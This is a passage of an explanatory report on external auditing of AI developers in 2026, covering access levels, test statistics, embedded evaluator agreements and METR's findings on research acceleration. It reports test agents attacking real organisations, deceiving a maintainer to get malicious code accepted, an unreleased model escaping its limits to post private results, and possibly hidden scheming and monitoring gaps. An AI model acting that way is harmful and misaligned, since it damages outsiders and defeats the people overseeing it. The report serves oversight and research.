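In July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an older one, AISI ran a challenge 122 times across seven models. The developers' classifiers were off, and the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

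Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of the 35 with Sol. The runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online, so one bad run could lead to others, which may explain part of the gap.

The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and AISI's security team didn't notice it until 28 July, through general monitoring. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. OpenAI added that the prompt had identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement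 quickly enough.

Other tests affected real companies. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations since April during misconfigured evaluations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI and a second outside tester had found further attempts to compromise other people's systems in July, some of them successful.

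Anthropic temporarily suspended external cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stopping was reasonable while the testers fixed their environments, but it also removed an outside check just after the models' behavior had shown the need for one. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could use an accident as an excuse for a long suspension. Testing agreements could limit this by stating in advance who may suspend the tests and what has to happen before they resume.

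AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution within its rules. These precautions take staff time, and a model that can't download ordinary tools may perform worse than it would for a real attacker. A full simulation, like the one AISI used for Astra, better protects people outside the test. But someone has to build a convincing imitation of the internet, and a model that detects the imitation may behave differently.

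### Adding capacity in an emergency

Public bodies can't afford to keep a full red team waiting for each developer, so they need a way to expand their teams quickly. They could pay specialists a retainer to be available at short notice. The American centre already has a group of experts from other agencies who take part in its evaluations.

Retainers work less well when several emergencies happen at once. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had agents attack real targets within weeks of one another. METR was investigating OpenAI's incident when AISI asked it to help with an independent review of AISI's own. A regulator with METR on retainer might have found METR's experts already busy. It would need to know its specialists' other commitments, and to train some specialists who don't also work for other organizations.

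Agreeing on access in advance saves time and has few drawbacks. METR and Redwood settled their terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company told the public what had happened, and began work that evening, but they didn't receive the broader set of transcripts until mid-August. An earlier agreement could have specified which records OpenAI would preserve, how it would select them and how much computing the investigators could use. The American centre's voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release and leave room for rapid changes.

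Shared tools help new people start sooner. AISI gives away Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, and Transect, which helps readers follow what an agent did. METR has released Hawk, a system for running large-scale evaluations, which at least one government unit uses. Common standards for records would also help. OpenAI's transcripts didn't show when each action took place, so METR's team spent part of its second visit working out how to estimate the times. Shared tools save days of preparation, but people still have to judge whether an odd message is a joke, a mistake or part of an attack.

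Automated auditing could add the most capacity, because AI agents can read far more than people can. Suppose the agents being audited misbehaved in 100 of 1,300 transcripts. An AI reader flags 80 of these and wrongly flags 60 others, so people examine 140 transcripts instead of 1,300. The 20 cases it missed are among the 1,160 transcripts it did not flag. If people checked 50 of those at random, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding none of the missed cases and might wrongly conclude that the AI reader was reliable.

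Investigators could measure the AI reader's errors better by including transcripts whose contents they already know and checking how many it gets right. They could also use a second model from a different developer, since two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things. Both methods need people who can recognise misbehaviour, so a regulator that cut its expert staff because AI could do the reading would have nobody to catch the AI's mistakes.

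## What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

Even skilled auditors can only draw conclusions from what the developer lets them see. An auditor who can only send questions to a model may learn that it sometimes gives dangerous answers, but not why. An auditor who reads the training records may find the cause without learning how often customers get such answers.

Later writers on access have built on the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading private models had mostly worked with black-box access. Many audit proposals didn't say what auditors should be able to see, and companies had lobbied to limit auditors' access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading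 its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" distinguishes black-box access, white-box access and degrees of "grey-box" access in between. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the code, data, documents and internal test results that surround a model. The paper concludes that closer scrutiny needs deeper access, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret their results otherwise.

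Suppose a developer claims that its agents never attack computer systems that are off limits. Seven kinds of access would each help an auditor check a different part of that claim.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | The agents attacked nothing off limits in 1,000 test tasks | They would do as well in other kinds of task |
| Visible reasoning | An agent wrote that a system was off limits, then attacked it | An agent that wrote nothing of the kind attacked by mistake |
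| Fine-tuning | A thief could remove the agents' restraint with a little extra training | Customers will see such attacks |
| White-box access | A search guided by the model's inner workings made its safeguards fail | A particular training task caused the weakness |
| Training records and earlier checkpoints | Training rewarded agents for probing systems that were off limits | The agents attacked nobody once staff began to use them |
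| Internal logs | Agents attacked three outside systems in the recorded runs | They attacked none in runs that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | Staff saw an alert and let the test continue | No other employee saw an earlier alert |

A developer can grant some of these kinds of access without the others. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR and Redwood Research read OpenAI's transcripts, which are internal logs, but couldn't see from them how training had produced the behaviour.

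### From questions and answers to the model's weights

Black-box queries show what the system does when someone uses it, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this much access, which also carries fewer risks than deeper access. If a developer claims that its system never behaves in a certain way, one successful attack in testing is enough to disprove the claim.

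Good results are harder to interpret. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. If a request fails, a black-box tester can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters because a separate filter wouldn't prevent misuse of the model if its weights were stolen.

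Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor who can read it may be able to tell a deliberate attack from an accident. If an agent breaks into the wrong server, its reasoning may show that it misread an address, which clearer instructions might fix, or that it noted the server was off limits and carried on, which is more serious. But the written reasoning may be incomplete. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites work in which Anthropic found signs in a model's internal activity of things its written reasoning never mentioned. The paper also warns that safety training may make models better at concealing their reasoning.

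Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. When a model fails a dangerous task, an auditor can fine-tune it to find out whether it lacks the ability or has it but doesn't use it. METR (2024) argued for testing an enhanced model instead of the one the developer supplies because thieves or employees might modify the model, users will try many clever prompts and tools, and the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the evaluators' particular tasks.

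The auditor has to make sure that fine-tuning doesn't teach the model the skill being tested. The auditor could check this by training a much weaker model on the same examples. If the weaker model then passes the test too, the examples probably taught it the skill. Even a sound result shows what the model could do if someone else fine-tuned it, and gives little evidence of how often the commercial version misbehaves.

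White-box access also gives an auditor the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while answering) and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attacker tries one prompt after another and looks at the results, whereas gradients let an attacker calculate which change would bring the model closer to failing. This makes attacks more efficient, so Casper and colleagues argue that safeguards that survive them deserve more confidence.

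Activations may also reveal dangerous knowledge or deceptive aims that don't appear in a model's answers. But researchers are still a long way from being able to declare a model free of such aims. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) acknowledges that, even with perfect access, it isn't clear how to test properly for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

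### Records, logs and people

Apollo Research describes three ways to examine a training run. Auditors can test earlier checkpoints, inspect the data and rewards, or review the decisions staff made during the run.

An earlier checkpoint may show a tendency that later training hid. The training data and rewards can then help explain it. If one faulty dataset taught the model to cheat, the developer can remove that dataset. If hundreds of training tasks each rewarded cheating slightly, the problem is much harder to fix, and the developer's staff may be under pressure to settle for the easier explanation.

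The record of decisions matters because developers react to what they see during training. Staff who notice alarming behaviour may add examples of better behaviour and continue training. Each correction can be reasonable, but after 20 of them the developer may have selected a model whose remaining problems its staff can't see. An auditor who knew only that the final model showed no problems would miss this. Apollo thinks developers could share a log of such decisions with less risk to their secrets than sharing training data would pose, though researchers don't yet know how much correction is too much.

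Internal logs are evidence of what a model did. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that Anthropic found its three cases of models reaching real systems by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. According to the article, two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

A log with no alarms is reassuring only if the monitoring works. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, in an exercise separate from their study of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers could read code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a weakness that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. An auditor who received only the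 alerts would have had little chance of finding it. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Interviews help auditors discover what they should have asked for. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer might mention a test that went wrong but doesn't appear in any document the auditor requested. But employees can be mistaken, and those who know most may be afraid to talk. If the developer has to approve each interviewee, as OpenAI's current terms with outside assessors partly require, an auditor can't conclude that nobody inside was worried just because no interviewee raised concerns.

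### Access and assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels for how much confidence an audit deserves, which depends on more than access. Audits at the lower levels mostly support conclusions about one system. The second level requires more non-public information than the first, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

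A first-level auditor could report that the agents in the running example stayed within bounds during testing, assuming that the developer supplied the right model and described its safeguards truthfully. Auditors at the highest level could drop that assumption because they would have ruled out serious deception. Access to more material doesn't automatically raise the level. An auditor with access to the model's weights would still depend on the developer's honesty if the developer chose every log and interviewee. Proving that the tested model is the one customers use is a separate technical problem.

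Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. For instance, a finding about agents with no internet access should expire the day the developer gives them access.

### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Clean test results are the most common evidence of safety, and statistics can show how much they prove. If a model fails at random with probability f, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

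(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. A model at that limit would fail about 30,000 times in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials can't show that. Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure in a million.

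If each of Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. A tester who made 1,000 such runs would have had only a 2 per cent chance of seeing a case.

The limit of 3/n holds only for the same model, with the same safeguards, on the same kind of inputs. If the developer retrains the model, the count of clean trials starts again at zero. Safeguards can make an even bigger difference. OpenAI found that its agents compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often in the set-up that ChatGPT uses. The developer's own staff might run the model without safeguards. If safeguards cut failures by a factor of 100, a limit of 0.3 per cent with them would allow a failure rate of up to 30 per cent without them.

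Inputs are the hardest of the three to match. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may answer the first question properly and fail later in the conversation. If 1 per cent of 10 million uses were long conversations of a kind the testers left out, and the model failed in a tenth of them, it would fail 10,000 times. Single-prompt tests would not have revealed these failures, however many the model passed. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they search for inputs that make the model fail and then use them repeatedly.

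The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only 60 per cent, 1,000 apparently clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.5 per cent. Reading a model's reasoning can help testers notice more failures, and they can use white-box attacks to search for failures directly. Neither method changes the calculation for random trials, but both give auditors more evidence.

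### Apollo's case for employee-like access

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outside assessors need almost the same access as a developer's employees. Apollo claims that some of the most severe failures may arise during training and internal deployment, and that tests of the final checkpoint shortly before release can't reveal them. It concludes that assessors should work inside the company while it builds and uses its models. Apollo would benefit because it wants to do this work, so its reasoning deserves a careful check.

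The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that serious failures can come before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another case from the same week, in which an unreleased OpenAI model with instructions to keep its test results private broke out onto the internet and posted them publicly. Apollo's argument requires only that failures inside a company happen and can be serious. These cases don't show that such failures are more common or more harmful than failures after release, when millions of people can use a model.

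The claim about final-checkpoint tests is partly right. A test before launch comes too late to prevent an attack during development, and the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack might never have had such a test, since OpenAI didn't plan to release it. A test of the model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use or how staff respond to an alert. Models may also behave better or worse when they recognise a test.

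A tendency that develops in training can survive into the final model, where testers may find it. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK institute saw it attack targets outside its task in a simulation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which did better on one of its tests tended to do better in real use, so such tests still have some value. The benefit of testing earlier checkpoints depends on how much easier a problem is to see during training than afterwards, which is an empirical question. In July, Apollo's staff wrote that they were "very uncertain" about this, though they thought scheming would likely be easier to detect during training. If a model hid its aims equally well throughout, testing more checkpoints wouldn't help.

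Even if both claims are true, they don't establish that auditors need employee-like access, because lesser access could fill part of the gap. AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when it passes the previous best model during training or gains new tools. Apollo itself proposed in July that outsiders could send developers a fixed set of tests to run on their own checkpoints. Outsiders could also examine only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or practise on an old training run whose secrets have lost some of their value.

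All these methods depend on the outsider knowing what to ask for. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 reached an internal team and the on-call staff, and a fixed set of tests would not have revealed them. Someone with wide access to conversations and incident reports might have found them. Employee-like access is therefore most valuable for finding problems that nobody has thought to test for, and for checking how a company handles them.

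Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives the argument a more precise form. It says developers must be able to support four claims about whether a model works against its own developer:

- Training didn't reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests and red teaming found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

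An outsider with only the finished model can examine the second claim, but needs training records for the first and internal logs for the third. The fourth requires access to the model's reasoning and the company's monitoring. This is a reason to give deep access to auditors who are asked to verify all four claims, though an auditor with a narrower question could manage with less. Even with deep access, an auditor could not verify that a model "never" attempted something in internal use unless the logs were complete.

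### Leaks, volume and false reassurance

Developers' main objection is that outsiders might leak their weights or trade secrets. Reuters has reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. Casper and colleagues describe a fairly good safeguard for weights, a form of access in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy it. Training data and written reasoning are valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep the analysis on its own computers and limit how much data leaves them. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, they used company devices that never left the premises.

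Ideas are harder to contain, because an assessor could remember a new training method that takes two sentences to explain, and no network control would prevent that. The usual protections are confidentiality agreements and internal discipline. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames even internally, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, and the deepest training inspections may require the details that rivals want most. A developer has a reasonable case for withholding those details until an auditor shows why a particular question depends on them.

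Evaluators also need to protect the test questions they hold back, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) looked for safeguards that would protect both sides when evaluators work remotely.

A more practical objection is the volume of material. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports and to miss anything it doesn't have time to review. AI tools can read more, but Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that these tools can make mistakes and need evaluation themselves.

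Random sampling only partly solves this problem. If a team reads 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from 100,000 and finds no attack, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit at about 300 transcripts with an attack. That would rule out a widespread problem, but even one attack like the one on Hugging Face is too many. To find rare events, the team needs leads, which is a reason to give it more access. A remark in an interview or an old alert may direct it to the few transcripts that matter.

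A third objection is that deep access may make an audit look more conclusive than it is. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase its risk. An essay from Redwood Research argues that the evidence doesn't strongly support the reliability claims behind such judgements, including some that METR relied on. That evidence comes from capability tests and from "auditing games", in which investigators look for flaws that someone has planted in a model. These games are useful practice, but flaws that arise on their own may be harder to find.

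Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that work inside developers "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Auditors usually deal with limited access by publishing what they couldn't examine, but customers and ministers may read only the headline. Auditors could make the headline harder to misread by including the limits of the test. After 1,000 trials without a failure, "failures in no more than 0.3 per cent of tasks like these, with safeguards on" is less reassuring than "passed" but much closer to what the trials show.

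## Evaluators working inside the developer

Before the autumn of 2026, evaluators asked for access close to an employee's but mostly did not have it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. In it he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in his newsletter, thezvi.

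Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, says these evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to employees. They could then verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments and notice what its staff had missed. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so companies and evaluators had to negotiate the terms.

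### Bargaining over publication

Publication was a sticking point. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. Suppose a new training method makes a model much better at long tasks but also teaches it to hide its mistakes. An evaluator who can't mention the method could report that the model hides mistakes but not explain why, so readers couldn't judge whether the developer's next model will have the same fault.

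On 14 October METR proposed principles for this kind of work. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Employees may hold back if a manager is listening, and if a report comes out a year late, the company has probably replaced the model it describes.

METR accepts that a developer may have a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from an assessor's published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out two rights it wants in return: to disclose whether the developer removed anything, and to disclose whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. These rights prevent a developer from hiding its redactions, but don't limit how much it can redact.

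### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic's leaders have encouraged staff to work directly with the METR team.

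The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the neural network). The first two restrictions are easy to justify and probably don't hinder an assessor much. Not seeing the architecture is a bigger handicap. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would become less reliable, and METR would have to learn of the change from Anthropic's staff or infer it from the model's behaviour.

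Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require "narrowly defined" redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what they cover.

METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

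SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives an evaluator some reason to avoid offending the company, because Anthropic decides both whether the current review is published and whether the next one has more access. Anthropic could remove that pressure by setting in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier.

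Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison is unfavorable to the company, since large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. In 2014 the Federal Reserve's teams at the biggest American banking groups were about three times the size of METR's. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

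### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms at length. Each organisation has its own project with an agreed scope.

Apollo will assess its four claims about whether OpenAI's models work against their developer. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo will publish one report on what training rewarded, and another on testing, internal deployment and whether anyone would detect subversion by a model. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

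METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. This is a sensible place to look, because OpenAI's investigators found that an earlier run had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The project could easily miss a fault that arose in a different run. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second project, about monitoring, but not on its scope.

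Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public. The prototype in the Hugging Face attack was an internal-only model, so Transluce could find a serious gap in the testing of a similar model and be unable to warn the public.

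Goodfire, which studies the computations inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but its purpose is to improve the models, not to report whether OpenAI meets a standard, so it isn't an audit.

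| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people from Apollo |
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Open to assessors | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each project needs |
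| Closed to assessors | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Slack, the staff messaging service, and whatever lies outside the agreed scope |
| Choice of assessors and interviewees | Anthropic chose METR and encourages staff to work with it | OpenAI chose all four and limits whom they can talk to |
| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
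| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can contest in public | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment; OpenAI gives Apollo and Transluce tools and computing power |

### Publishing what employees say

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

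Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff let training continue after seeing a model switch off a monitor. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can search the monitoring records for the alert and publish what it finds. But if the decision to continue appears only in a Slack conversation, Apollo can't see it. The limit on Slack therefore makes the attestation rule considerably stricter than it looks, because Slack messages are one of the best ways to confirm an employee's account without the company's help.

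The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken, and Apollo may still learn which records to request from an interview it can't publish. The rule mainly limits what Apollo can publish about matters that no record covers, such as why a manager ignored a warning.

Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives readers some protection. North Korea's refusal in 1993 mattered because the IAEA could describe the two sites it had asked to see and explain why. A refused attestation would matter similarly only if Apollo could say what the attestation was about, and confidentiality may prevent that.

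### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they give nothing like an employee's access. The projects are short pilots without Slack, and OpenAI limits the interviews. None of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was one of the main tasks that Anthropic had described for embedded evaluators.

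Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said "nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate, since Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access.

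The three dismissed employees may have a grievance, but their criticism about access fits the terms that OpenAI published. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more cautious in interviews, which could affect the assessments.

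OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. The claim is plausible, since the Accord calls for outside auditors, though Altman had promised more than that. OpenAI says it developed the procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and published them to advance discussion of norms that nobody has yet standardised. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, considers the four projects reasonable if they lead to wider ones.

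OpenAI's terms are fairly generous for answering a question both sides have agreed in advance. Apollo, for example, gets some of the training records and logs it needs for its four claims. OpenAI also lists source code among the resources it may share, whereas Anthropic withholds its models' architecture. Another advantage of a fixed project is that six people can finish it.

The pledge mattered because employee-like access is most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the scope, and an assessor has little chance of finding these in a project confined to one training run or a set of tests. Short engagements are also weaker deterrents, because a manager who wants to avoid attention can wait for the assessors to leave.

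### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It is the best test so far of what evaluators can achieve with deep access to a developer. If AI systems sped up their own development enough, dangerous abilities could appear before safeguards were ready. Anthropic holds most of the evidence on whether its own research is speeding up that much.

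METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

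METR also saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent ones, which METR knew only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

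The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR said the lower number might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reasons for caution. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR also thought the estimate could prove too low in the future if AI takes over more research tasks.

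METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, if half the time on a project is spent waiting for training runs, doing the other half 12 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. An assessor who relied only on interviews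 could have badly overstated the acceleration.

Access to the unreleased models changed the estimate only modestly. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 when it released a model called Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was 1.9. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The extra models did more to show what kind of change had taken place. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could interpret the data as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The later internal models make that explanation much less convincing. The same article notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that the internal data changed their minds.

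### The public and private versions of one report

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had completed in August. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", while in the private version its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

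METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version described the acceleration as less than two, which a reader could have taken to mean 1.2 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

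This criticism holds even if everything in the published wording is true. Anthropic did estimate a factor below two, but the wording was misleading because it omitted how close the estimate was to two and that the company thought the true figure might be higher. An outsider checking the public statement against the public evidence could not have discovered the omission, whereas METR only had to compare the two versions.

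The wording mattered because Anthropic uses estimates of acceleration to decide when it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. After reading a later assessment by her METR colleagues, Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

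METR had less access for its earlier reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR doubted the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report depended substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen through other work. By November, METR had seen enough to say in which direction the public account was wrong.

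### What Anthropic removed

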